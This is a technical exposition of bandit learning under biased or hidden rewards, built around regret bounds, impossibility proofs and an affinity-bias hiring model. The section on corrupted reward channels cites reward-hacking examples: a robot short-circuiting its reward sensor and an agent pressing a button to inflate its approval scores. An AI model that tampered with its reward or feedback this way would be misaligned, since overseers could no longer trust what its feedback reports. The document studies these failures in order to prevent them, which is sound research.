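# Minimising regret in bandits when feedback is biased and the true reward is never seen

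## Bandits in which the reward is hidden

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model in which a learner chooses one of K options, called arms, in each of n rounds. Each arm gives a random reward whose average the learner does not know at the start, and the learner wants as much total reward as possible. It has to use some rounds to find out which arm is good and the others to benefit from what it has found. In the version with biased feedback, the learner sees only a distorted signal of the reward, but still wants the highest true reward.

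William R. Thompson introduced bandit problems in 1933 with medical trials in mind. He objected to trials that keep assigning treatments blindly as evidence against one of them accumulates. *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2020) traces the name to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how animals and people learn, commissioned a two-lever slot machine for their human subjects ("one-armed bandit" is old slang for a slot machine). Large technology companies now use bandit algorithms to place adverts, recommend news and set prices.

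### Arms, gaps and regret

In the standard stochastic problem, each arm i has a fixed reward distribution with mean μ_i. In round t the learner chooses an arm A_t, using only what it observed in earlier rounds, and the reward X_t is a fresh draw from that arm's distribution. The learner's rule for choosing arms is its policy, and the number of rounds n is the horizon.

Write μ* for the largest of the K means. The gap of arm i is Δ_i = μ* − μ_i, the average amount the learner gives up by choosing arm i once. Regret is the expected shortfall over all n rounds against someone who knew the best arm and always chose it:

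R(n) = n μ* − E[X_1 + X_2 + … + X_n]

The expectation E averages over the random draws and any randomness in the policy. A learner that always picks arms at random has regret proportional to n. A good policy should at least have sublinear regret, which means that the average regret per round, R(n)/n, goes to zero as n grows.

Nearly every proof about bandits starts from a second way of writing the same quantity. Let T_i(n) be the number of times the learner chooses arm i in n rounds. Then

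R(n) = Σ_i Δ_i E[T_i(n)]

The learner chooses exactly one arm per round, and choosing arm i adds Δ_i to the regret on average, whatever happened before. Summing these amounts round by round gives the first formula, and grouping the rounds by arm gives the second.

Suppose three arms have means 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, so the gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Over 1,000 rounds a learner chooses them 800, 150 and 50 times. Its regret is 0.1 × 150 + 0.3 × 50 = 30. Always choosing the first arm would earn 700 on average, while this learner earns 560 + 90 + 20 = 670, which is 30 less. The 50 choices of the worst arm add as much regret as the 150 choices of the middle one. A learner that split its rounds equally would have a regret of about 133, and twice that over 2,000 rounds.

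### Reward and feedback

In the standard problem, the learner sees the reward X_t. Here X_t is hidden, and the learner instead sees feedback Y_t, which depends on the chosen arm but need not have mean μ_i. In each round, the learner chooses A_t based on past choices and feedback, the arm generates X_t, and the learner then observes Y_t.

*On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models hiring as a bandit with a hidden reward. Each arm is a group of candidates who share the same relevant traits, such as a skill set, and the reward is how good a hire from that group really is. The feedback is the panel's impression, which can be biased by people's preference for candidates like themselves. Waiting to see how the hire turns out does not reveal the true reward in this model, because the assessors' perception stays biased for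 the whole period in which the panel is making decisions.

Suppose two groups have true means of 0.6 and 0.4, and the panel's impressions average half of the true value for the first group and nine tenths for the second. The feedback means are then 0.30 and 0.36. A panel that trusts its impressions hires from the second group every time. Its regret is 0.2 per hire, or 200 over 1,000 hires, although it is doing well by its own records.

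Regret is still measured on the hidden reward. Neither formula for R(n) contains Y_t, so the feedback affects regret only by influencing which arms the learner chooses. The learner also cannot check its own performance. In the standard problem it can total its rewards at the end, but here it can only total the feedback, and that total can rise while the true reward falls. Unless something ties Y_t to the true means, no policy can guarantee sublinear regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári use a separate heading, partial monitoring, for problems in which the learner does not observe its reward.

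Most of the large literature on bandits that change over time concerns a different difficulty. In a restless bandit, the arms' reward distributions drift whether or not the learner chooses them. In a rested bandit, an arm changes only when the learner chooses it. In a rotting bandit, an arm's mean reward falls as the learner keeps choosing it, as with an advert that viewers grow tired of. In all of these, the learner observes the same reward it is trying to maximise. If the advert's click rate drops from 10% to 4%, the advert is worth less, and the learner should consider another.

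With biased feedback, the signal can change while the true means stay fixed. Faw and colleagues study a case in which a group's apparent merit shifts with its share of past hires. If the panel's average score for the best group falls from 0.6 to 0.3 because the panel has changed, the algorithm should keep hiring from that group. A falling signal can therefore call for opposite actions in the two settings. An algorithm that tracks changes in the observed mean is suitable for the advert, but with the panel it will follow the distortion.

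When the rewards themselves change, the best arm may change too, and Lattimore and Szepesvári recommend comparing the learner with a sequence of arms. The single best arm remains the right comparison when only the feedback changes.

### How many observations it takes to tell two arms apart

Even honest feedback is noisy, and the usual assumption about the noise is that it is sub-Gaussian. A random variable Z is σ-sub-Gaussian if

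E[exp(λZ)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ.

Large values of Z are at most about as likely as they would be for a Gaussian (normal) variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Gaussian noise satisfies the condition, and so does any bounded noise with mean zero. For example, if a reward lies between 0 and 1, its deviation from its mean is ½-sub-Gaussian. The assumption is useful because it makes averages converge quickly to the true mean. With σ = 1, the average of m independent observations exceeds the true mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−mε²/2).

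Now take two arms whose means differ by Δ, and let the learner try each of them m times before committing to the one with the higher average. The averages come out in the wrong order with probability at most exp(−mΔ²/4). A wrong commitment costs up to nΔ, so the learner wants the chance of one to be about 1/n, and solving exp(−mΔ²/4) = 1/n gives

m = 4 log(n)/Δ²

where log is the natural logarithm. For a horizon of 100,000 and a gap of 0.1, that is about 4,600 trials of each arm. For a gap of 0.2 it is about 1,150. (The constant 4 belongs to this crude scheme, which also needs to know Δ in advance. The dependence on log(n)/Δ² is the part that survives in better ones.)

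Each trial of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, so exploration adds about 4 log(n)/Δ in total. This total is larger when the arms are close, because the extra trials needed to tell them apart outweigh the smaller loss per trial. The number of observations needed is inversely proportional to the square of the observed difference, so if biased feedback halves that difference without changing the noise, the learner needs four times as many. Each choice of the worse arm still loses as much true reward as before.

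### The benchmark for unbiased feedback

Could a cleverer policy get by with far fewer observations? To show that it could not, one needs a measure of how much a single observation reveals. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy. For distributions P and Q with densities p and q,

D(P, Q) = E[log(p(X)/q(X))], with X drawn from P.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average evidence, per observation, that the data come from P and not from Q. It is zero when P and Q are identical. For two Gaussians with variance 1 whose means differ by Δ, it equals Δ²/2, which is where the square of the gap comes from. For yes-or-no outcomes with success probabilities p and q, it equals p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

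Evidence adds up over rounds. If two bandit problems differ only in the distribution of arm i, only rounds spent on that arm help the learner tell them apart. With unbiased feedback, the divergence between the distributions of the whole game's record under the two problems is therefore E[T_i(n)] times the divergence between the two versions of arm i, where the expectation is taken under the first problem.

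In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins used two nearly indistinguishable problems to find the least regret a sensible policy can have. The definition of "sensible" has to exclude policies such as always choosing arm 1, which has no regret when arm 1 happens to be best. The usual condition is consistency, which means that regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n on every problem in the class. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a modern version of the argument, which runs as follows for Gaussian rewards with variance 1.

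Suppose arm i is not the best. A second problem is identical except that the mean of arm i is higher by slightly more than Δ_i, so that arm i is now the best. A consistent policy has to choose arm i rarely in the first problem and nearly always in the second. The policy makes an error if it chooses arm i in more than half the rounds of the first problem, or in at most half the rounds of the second. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the probabilities of these two errors add up to at least ½ exp(−D), where D is the divergence between the records from the two problems. Either error adds regret proportional to n. For the regret to stay below every power of n, D must therefore grow at least as fast as log(n).

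But D is roughly E[T_i(n)] × Δ_i²/2. So the policy must choose arm i at least about 2 log(n)/Δ_i² times, and summing over arms with the decomposition formula gives the Lai–Robbins benchmark:

R(n) ≥ Σ 2 log(n)/Δ_i, up to lower-order terms,

where the sum runs over the arms with a positive gap. Lai and Robbins also gave a policy whose regret matches this in the limit, so the benchmark is exact for large n.

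For gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 and a horizon of 100,000 rounds, the formula gives a regret of about 307, compared with about 13,300 for a learner that splits its rounds equally among the three arms. Ten times as many rounds add only about 61 to the benchmark. The formula describes long horizons, though. At n = 1,000 it gives 184, more than the 133 that equal splitting loses, so the terms it neglects still matter at that horizon.

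The benchmark depends on the gaps and becomes useless as a gap shrinks to zero. A second kind of bound holds over all problems at once. If every gap is of order √(K/n), the learner has too few rounds to identify the best arm reliably, and its regret grows by that gap in a good part of the n rounds, for a total of order √(nK). No policy can guarantee regret of a smaller order on every problem with unit-variance Gaussian noise, even with unbiased feedback.

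### Three families of algorithms

The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm chooses the arm with the highest score, which is the arm's observed average so far plus a margin that shrinks as the arm is tried more. In one version the margin is √(4 log(n)/T_i), where T_i is the number of times arm i has been tried. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that the regret for this version is at most Σ 16 log(n)/Δ_i, summed over the arms with a positive gap Δ_i, plus three times the sum of the gaps.

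EXP3 is designed for adversarial bandits, in which the rewards may follow any bounded sequence. It chooses arms at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with each arm's estimated total reward. To correct for arms it seldom tries, it divides each observation by the probability of choosing that arm.

Elimination algorithms work in phases. They try every remaining arm equally often, drop the arms whose averages are below the highest by more than a set margin, then shrink the margin and repeat with more trials per arm. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives a version whose regret grows logarithmically with the horizon.

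These guarantees all assume that the observed number is the reward. If the feedback means in the hiring example stay at 0.30 and 0.36, more data only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

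## Why some assumption about the feedback is needed

No policy can guarantee sublinear regret without some assumption about the feedback. A short proof compares two worlds that have different best arms but produce the same feedback under any policy.

### Two worlds with the same feedback

Let the reward be 1 for a good hire and 0 for a bad one. The panel never mistakes a bad hire for a good one, but it recognises a good hire only with probability equal to the arm's weight. The feedback is 1 when the panel recognises a good hire and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the true mean times the weight.

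| | Arm 1: true mean × weight | Arm 2: true mean × weight |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| World B | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

In world A, four in five hires from group 1 are good, but the panel overlooks half of the good ones. In world B, the same is true of group 2 instead. In both worlds, choosing either arm returns a 1 with probability 0.4, regardless of what happened before.

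Now run any policy in both worlds. It makes its first choice before it has any feedback, so it chooses arm 1 with the same probability in A as in B. The first piece of feedback has the same distribution in both, and the second choice depends only on the first choice and that feedback, so it too has the same distribution. Continuing round by round, every possible record of choices and feedback is exactly as likely in A as in B. The expected number of choices of each arm is therefore also the same. Arm 2 is the mistake in world A and arm 1 is the mistake in world B, each with a gap of 0.4, so

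R_A(n) = 0.4 E[T_2(n)] and R_B(n) = 0.4 E[T_1(n)].

Since T_1(n) + T_2(n) = n, the two regrets add up to 0.4n, so at least one of them is 0.2n or more. Over 1,000 hires, the policy loses at least 200 good hires in one of the worlds. It can lower its regret in one world only by raising it in the other. For example, always choosing arm 1 gives zero regret in A and 0.4n in B.

The argument holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power, knows the horizon, and knows that the world is either A or B, so that one weight is 0.5 and the other is 1. The learner is missing only which weight belongs to which arm. If it knew this, it could divide each arm's average feedback by that arm's weight and recover the mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.4.

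The weights in this example are constant and at least 0.5, so neither changing weights nor a fading signal causes the learner to fail.

### When the weights lie between w and 1

Suppose the learner knows that every weight is a constant between some number w and 1, and knows nothing else about them. Give the two arms true means of 1 and w, with weights w and 1. Both feedback means are then w. Swapping the arms gives a second world with the same feedback, and the gap in each is 1 − w. By the same addition as before, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least

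(1 − w)n/2.

For w = 0.5 this is 0.25n. For w = 0.9, when the panel overlooks at most one good hire in ten, it is 0.05n, which still grows in proportion to the horizon.

The bound grows with the number of arms. With K arms, there are K worlds to consider, each with a different best arm. In each world, the best arm has mean 1 and weight w, and the others have mean w and weight 1. The regrets in the K worlds add up to (1 − w)(K − 1)n, so at least one is no less than (1 − w)(1 − 1/K)n. With ten arms and w = 0.5, that is 0.45n.

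Knowing w still protects the learner from the worst arms. The best arm's mean feedback is at least wμ*, and no arm's mean feedback exceeds its true mean. An arm whose true mean is below wμ* therefore cannot have the highest mean feedback, and with constant weights a standard bandit algorithm will rarely choose it.

An arm is provably not the best only if its feedback mean is below w times the highest feedback mean. With w = 0.5 and feedback means of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the third arm has a true mean of at most 0.4 and the first has at least 0.6, so the third cannot be the best. The second could have a true mean of 0.8, so it remains a candidate. A learner can therefore avoid some arms without being able to prove that they are inferior. If the best arm has mean 1 and weight 0.5, and another has mean 0.45 and weight 1, their feedback means are 0.5 and 0.45, which are too close to exclude either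 arm.

### More data, randomisation and prior beliefs

A longer horizon does not help, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the feedback in worlds A and B is zero for each arm, so no number of rounds provides evidence to distinguish them. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives a general version for learners that see only a proxy score, such as a language model's rating. For any rule such a learner uses to stop and choose an arm, there are two problems with identical observations but different best arms.

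Economists call a quantity partially identified when even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policy maker who must choose between a new policy and the status quo, for instance by extrapolating from results in other countries. They assume that the data are Gaussian and that, in a range of cases, the data fit both a beneficial and a harmful policy. Under these conditions every decision rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some.

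The reason is similar to the two-world argument. Suppose a second rule did at least as well as the first everywhere. It would have to adopt the policy at least as often as the first when the policy is good, and at most as often when it is bad. Because the same data arise in both cases, it would have to adopt the policy exactly as often, and with Gaussian data the two rules must then be the same. When the data do identify the effect, many rules are inadmissible, and in the simplest Gaussian case only rules with a fixed cut-off are admissible.

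Randomising does not escape the bound, because the expectations in the proof already average over the policy's own randomness. It does, however, reduce the worst case. A learner that flips a fair coin in every round has a regret of 0.2n in both A and B, which is the best possible guarantee, and half the worst-case regret of always choosing one arm. More generally, suppose the feedback shows only that μ_1 − μ_2 lies between −L and U, with L and U both positive. A learner that chooses arm 1 in a fraction p of rounds loses at most (1 − p)U per round if arm 1 is better and pL if arm 2 is better. The two are equal at

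p = U/(U + L),

where the loss is UL/(U + L) per round. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021) credits this rule to the economist Charles Manski.

With w = 0.5 and feedback means of 0.45 and 0.3, the true means lie in the ranges 0.45 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.6. Arm 1 may be better by as much as 0.6 or worse by as much as 0.15. The rule chooses it 80% of the time and loses at most 0.12 per round. The rule also shows that (1 − w)n/2 is the right bound for two arms. Its loss per round is at most UL/(U + L), which is never more than (U + L)/4. U + L is the combined width of the two ranges, and each range is at most 1 − w wide, so the loss per round never exceeds (1 − w)/2. Measuring the feedback means first adds only a sublinear amount.

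A learner with a prior over the two worlds can choose an arm, but the data never correct the prior. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A against B change only if the observations are more likely in one world than in the other, and here they are equally likely in both. A learner that starts out 70% sure of world A is therefore still 70% sure after a million rounds. It always chooses arm 1, so its regret is 0.4n if the world is B, and 0.12n averaged over its own prior. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) makes this objection to Bayesian rules in policy problems and replaces the part of the prior that the data cannot test with a worst case over all priors that fit the data.

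The same problem is easy to miss when researchers use language models to grade answers. They often fit a statistical model of the grader's bias and subtract the estimate. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), researchers cannot identify such a bias from the grades, so the prior determines the size of the correction. They can, however, identify bias towards an answer's position by showing the grader the same pair of answers in both orders.

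### The order of the arms and the level of the rewards

Minimising regret requires knowing which arm is best, but not how good it is. Some kinds of distortion hide only the second. In the affinity model of Faw and colleagues, one function f turns each arm's share of past choices into its weight. Compare two cases with the same initial counts and the same noise:

- True means of 0.8 and 0.4, with f(x) = x/2. At a share of x, the feedback means are 0.4x and 0.2x.
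- True means of 0.4 and 0.2, with f(x) = x. At a share of x, the feedback means are again 0.4x and 0.2x.

No policy can tell these cases apart, but arm 1 is the best in both, so the ambiguity does not prevent sublinear regret. However, the learner cannot know how much regret it has, because multiplying all the true means by a constant and dividing f by the same constant never changes the feedback. If it chooses arm 2 in 500 rounds, its regret is 200 in the first case and 100 in the second.

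The level starts to matter once there is an alternative outside the distorted system. Suppose the employer can also use a contractor whose value is known to be 0.5 per round. Group 1 is then the best choice by 0.3 in the first case, and the contractor is best by 0.1 in the second. The feedback is still identical in both cases, so the worst-case regret is at least 0.075n by the formula UL/(U + L).

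Feedback can also preserve the order of single arms without preserving the order of all policies. Suppose three arms have true means of 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and feedback means of 0.8, 0.3 and 0, so the arms are in the right order. Splitting the rounds equally between arms 1 and 3 gives an average of 0.4 in both feedback and true reward, which is higher than arm 2's mean feedback of 0.3 but lower than its mean true reward of 0.5. A learner that can always choose arm 1 is unaffected, but one restricted to either this split or arm 2 would choose wrongly.

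A 2022 theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues, restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), shows how demanding the stronger requirement is. They call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. On a rich enough set of policies, such as all randomised ones, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order. On a finite set of policies, under mild conditions, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable even though it does not rank the policies in exactly the same order as the true reward.

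### The corrupted reward channel

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions move it between states, and each state has a reward. A bandit is the special case in which the agent can go to any state at any time. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) add a corruption function, which turns the true reward of a state into the reward the agent observes there. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes the maximum reward.

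Their no-free-lunch theorem is as follows. Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Let M be a class of environments in which the true reward can be any function of the state, and the observed reward can be any function of the state and the true reward. Then for every policy π, starting state s and horizon n,

Reg(M, π, s, n) ≥ ½ max Reg(M, π′, s, n),

where Reg(M, π, s, n) is the largest regret that π has in any environment in M, and the maximum is over all policies π′. So the best policy's worst-case guarantee is at most twice as good as that of the worst policy.

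The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a state with true reward r instead has true reward 1 − r, and a different corruption function keeps the observed reward the same. Any policy therefore behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. For the environment with the largest difference between the best and worst achievable total rewards, the policy's regrets there and in the mirror image add up to that difference, so at least one of them is at least half of it.

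This proof needs corruption that can inflate rewards. The mirror image of world A has true means of 0.2 and 0.6, so a feedback mean of 0.4 for arm 1 would require a weight of 2. Worlds A and B have weights of at most 1, so learning can be impossible even when the feedback never overstates the reward.

Everitt and colleagues then show that limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough for an agent that maximises expected true reward under a prior over environments. They allow only two corrupt states, and the agent can visit every state and stay in any of them. After exploring, it settles in the state that looks best under its prior. But the observations also fit an environment in which this state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest. For almost any prior, the agent's worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/N, where N is the number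 of states that might be corrupt, or 0.99 when N is 100.

Choosing at random from the states with high observed rewards does much better here. If at most q of N states are corrupt and high-reward states are plentiful, Everitt and colleagues bound the average regret by 1 − (1 − √(q/N))². With one corrupt state in a thousand, the bound is about 0.06 per step. It does not shrink with time, so total regret still grows linearly, but with a much smaller slope.

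### Observing a reward from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If that observation is corrupt, the agent has no other observation that would reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues therefore study decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state may observe the reward of another. For example, a robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

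An agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if the corruption is limited and it can observe each state from enough other states. Some states must be known to be safe, meaning that everything the agent observes there is correct, and at most q of the other states can be corrupt. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, and each state must be observable either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With observations from more than 2q states, a majority vote is always right because at most q of them can be wrong. Once the agent knows the rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning gives sublinear regret. Decoupling, which lets the agent observe a state's reward from other states, is not enough without a limit on the corruption, because the agent cannot distinguish a world with correct feedback from one in which every state gives the same false feedback.

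Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) restrict the corruption differently in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their agent learns from a supervisor's approval, and its actions may corrupt the scores, for instance by pressing a button that raises all of them. They assume that the corruption adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about, so it preserves the ranking of the actions but hides their true scores.

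A standard algorithm still fails because it gets feedback on the action it has just taken, so it credits the button press with the higher score. Uesato and colleagues instead draw two actions separately, one to take and one to get feedback on. The amount that corruption adds to the score is then unrelated to the action being scored, so it cancels out on average. They prove that the expected update to the policy is the same as it would be without corruption.

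In a bandit, the simplest second source is an occasional look at the true reward. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* lets the learner pay for human audits that reveal it. An arm's true mean equals its mean proxy score plus the mean difference between truth and proxy, and only audits can measure that difference. In one simulation, a learner without audits never identified the best arm. Auditing every choice identified it but cost 10,500 units, so the learner should audit selectively. But if the learner uses the scores to choose what to audit, a simple average of the audited cases can be biased.

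### Restricting the form of the distortion

When no second source exists, the assumption has to concern the distortion. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states and that corrupt observations stand out from their surroundings. Its algorithm marks the states that most violate this smoothness condition and replaces their rewards with the lowest values consistent with their trustworthy neighbours. In a small grid world, a standard agent trained on the corrupt reward earned an average true reward of 48. With the correction it earned 64, as much as an agent that saw the true reward, but training took 57,000 episodes instead of about 31,000. The algorithm's guarantee requires an optimal route that avoids all corrupt states.

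*The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud, 2022) treats a case closer to hiring. Each arm has a known list of characteristics and belongs to one of two known groups. The true mean is an unknown linear function of the characteristics, and the feedback adds an unknown constant for one group and subtracts it for the other. The feedback ranks arms correctly within a group, but the learner has to estimate the constant to compare arms across groups. This is possible because the same linear function applies to both groups. For instance, if two arms from different groups have identical characteristics, the constant is half the difference between their mean feedback. The worst-case regret grows roughly as n^(2/3), faster than the usual √n, because this is a partial monitoring problem in which the learner may have to keep choosing inferior arms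 to measure the bias.

Some plausible assumptions are too weak to prevent regret from growing linearly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on a definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which accepts a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states a reference policy visits. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally among three arms with true means of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the feedback means are 0, 1 and 0.8. The correlation is about 0.93, yet the feedback ranks the wrong arm first. If the true means of the last two arms were swapped and the feedback stayed the same, the learner could not distinguish the two cases, so its worst-case regret over n rounds is at least 0.1n. A high correlation limits how much the feedback differs from the true reward on average, but the best arm can depend on a small difference. A limit on the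 total distortion over all rounds does bound the regret this distortion causes, but *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses two worlds with identical feedback to show that regret of the order of that limit is unavoidable.

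## Weights that depend on how often an arm has been chosen

The affinity model of Faw and colleagues requires that the same function convert every arm's share of past choices into its weight. This requirement makes learning possible even if the learner does not know the function. Two arms with equal shares have equal weights, so the arm with the higher true mean also has the higher mean feedback.

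### The model

If the learner chooses arm i in round t, the mean of the feedback, given everything that happened before, is μ_i W_i(t), where

W_i(t) = f((T_i^0 + T_i(t − 1)) / (t_0 + t − 1)).

T_i(t − 1) is the number of times the learner chose arm i in the first t − 1 rounds. T_i^0 is the arm's initial count, which is at least 1, and t_0 is the sum of all arms' initial counts. The fraction inside f is the arm's share. The feedback's deviation from its mean is 1-sub-Gaussian.

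The bias function f is bounded, non-decreasing and L-Lipschitz. The Lipschitz condition means that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for any two shares x and y, so a small change in an arm's share can change its weight only slightly. The learner knows this form of the feedback but not f, the initial counts or the true means.

In the hiring example, the people a firm hires today help to choose its hires tomorrow, so each hire strengthens the panel's preference, or affinity, for one group. Faw and colleagues build three features into the model:

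- The panel starts with an affinity for each group, which may be misleading. The initial counts represent this.
- Hiring from a group increases the panel's affinity for it.
- Hiring from a group slightly decreases the panel's affinity for every other group, because the panel grows and the others become a smaller part of it.

Because of the third feature, an arm's weight can fall while the learner leaves it alone, which cannot happen in a rested bandit.

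### Three arms over five rounds

Take f(x) = x, so each arm's weight equals its share. Let the true means be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and let the initial counts be 1, 1 and 2. The learner chooses arms 3, 1, 2, 1 and 2 in that order.

| Before round | Counts | Weights | Feedback means | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.23, 0.15, 0.25 | arm 3 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.18, 0.12, 0.30 | arm 1 |
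| 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.33, 0.17, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.25 | arm 2 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 3 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.26, 0.17, 0.21 | arm 1 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 3 | 0.38, 0.25, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.15, 0.19 | arm 2 |
| 6 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.17 | |

Arm 3 has the lowest true mean but the highest feedback mean at the start, and choosing it widens its lead. Once the counts are level, the feedback means are in the right order, at a third of their true size. (The learner sees none of these means directly. With noise of standard deviation 1, it needs many rounds to notice differences this small.)

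Suppose the counts add up to N. Choosing an arm with share x raises that share by (1 − x)/(N + 1) and lowers any other arm's share y by y/(N + 1). Early choices therefore change the weights much more than later ones. When N is 1,000, no single choice changes a share by more than 0.001. With f(x) = x, the weights always add up to 1, so the learner can raise one arm's weight only by lowering others.

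### What the model covers

With f(x) = 1 the feedback is unbiased, and the model reduces to the standard bandit problem. The bias function can also be a power of the share, f(x) = x^α with α ≥ 1. The square root of x is excluded because its slope grows without limit as x approaches zero. If a learner samples ten arms equally, f(x) = x shrinks the gaps in the feedback to a tenth and f(x) = x² to a hundredth. If the noise stays the same, the learner needs 100 times as many observations with f(x) = x as with unbiased feedback, and 10,000 times as many with f(x) = x².

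A milder example is the sigmoid f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which rises from 0.5 to about 0.73 as the share goes from 0 to 1. Because the weight is never below one half, the learner needs at most about four times as many observations. Faw and colleagues also allow a cap or a floor on any valid f. A floor might describe a panel that always gives merit some weight, however few members a group has.

The model fixes the mean of the feedback and limits its noise, but otherwise leaves its distribution open. Write X for the hidden reward of arm i and W for the arm's weight. The feedback can then arise in at least three ways:

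- The panel scales the whole reward, so Y = WX. The noise shrinks along with the mean.
- The panel shifts the reward, so Y = X + μ_i(W − 1). The mean shrinks but the noise does not.
- The panel sees the reward with probability W and otherwise records a zero. With yes-or-no rewards, this is the panel that overlooks some of its good hires.

Shifting is the hardest of these for the learner when W is small, because the signal is weak but the noise stays at full strength. When the panel scales the reward instead, a learner that knows W can divide by it and recover X exactly.

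The affinity model is also a special case of partial monitoring, but the general guarantees for partial monitoring do not help here. With two arms and yes-or-no rewards, each round has 16 possible outcomes, determined by whether each arm's reward is 1 and whether the panel would notice it. In adversarial partial monitoring, an opponent chooses the outcomes and, as Faw and colleagues point out, can make the panel miss everything, which forces linear regret. The guarantees for random outcomes require the same distribution in every round, but here the distribution changes with the shares.

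### Why all arms need the same function

Now let each arm have its own bias function f_i. Constant functions of 0.5 and 1 are bounded, non-decreasing and Lipschitz, yet they produce the two worlds in which every policy must have linear regret. The functions do not have to be constant for this to happen. Compare two cases with the same initial counts:

- True means of 0.8 and 0.4, with f_1(x) = x/2 and f_2(x) = x.
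- True means of 0.4 and 0.8, with f_1(x) = x and f_2(x) = x/2.

In both cases, an arm with share x has a feedback mean of 0.4x, so the learner cannot tell the two cases apart by varying the shares. For any set of arm-specific functions, doubling an arm's true mean and halving its function leaves the feedback unchanged.

In hiring, the shared function means that a panel with 30% engineers favours engineers as much as a panel with 30% designers favours designers. The groups may start with different shares, but the gap shrinks if the firm hires equally from both. If two groups have initial counts of 10 and 90 and the firm then hires 5,000 people from each, their shares are 0.496 and 0.504. A prejudice against one group that does not depend on the group's share would not fade. The affinity model excludes such a prejudice, so its guarantees do not apply to a panel that has one.

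### When equal shares give no signal

A shared function still has to let some signal through. If f is zero everywhere, the feedback is pure noise and no policy can learn. A more interesting case is

f(x) = max(0, x − 1/2),

which is non-decreasing and 1-Lipschitz. It describes a panel that recognises merit only in a group that makes up more than half of it.

If two arms start with counts of 1 each and the learner alternates between them, every observation has weight zero, however long the learner continues. The learner always chooses arm 1 when its share is exactly 1/2 and arm 2 when its share is below 1/2, because the counts are level again after each pair of choices.

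Starting with unequal counts helps very little. An arm's effective sample size, the sum of the squared weights over its pulls, measures how much information those pulls give about its true mean. Suppose arm 1 starts with a count of 20 and arm 2 with 10, and the learner alternates between them, beginning with arm 1. When the counts add up to N, arm 1 has a weight of 10/(2N). Its squared weights add up to only about 0.43 over an infinite number of rounds, so its pulls give less than half as much information as one undistorted observation, and arm 2's pulls give none.

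If f and the initial counts are known, a policy can do much better by choosing the arms in long blocks. It first chooses arm 1 m times, where m is large compared with the initial counts. Arm 1's weight is then close to 1/2 for most of the block, which gives an effective sample size of about m/4. The policy then chooses arm 2 3m times. The first m of these choices give no information, because arm 2's share is below 1/2. Over the remaining 2m choices, arm 2's share rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and its weight from 0 to 1/4, which gives an effective sample size of about 0.057m.

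The policy can now estimate each arm's true mean by ΣWY/ΣW², summed over that arm's pulls. The variance of this estimate is at most 1 divided by the arm's effective sample size. Telling the arms apart reliably therefore requires m of order log(n)/Δ², as with unbiased feedback but with a larger constant. The policy can then commit to the better arm and ignore the feedback. If the gap is known, the regret is logarithmic in n. If not, setting m to about n^(2/3) gives regret of order n^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

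Here the learner only needs to know that f(3/4) is positive. It can hold arm 1's share close to 3/4 while it collects observations, and later do the same for arm 2. Since the shares match, the weights on the two sets of observations match too.

With many arms, this method needs a very long history. To find out anything about an arm, the learner must have chosen it more often than all the others together, including the initial counts. Measuring each further arm therefore at least doubles the length of the history. With ten arms, the history at the end is at least 2⁹ = 512 times as long as it was when the learner finished measuring the first. This factor does not depend on n, so the regret is still sublinear, but the method would help only over very long horizons.

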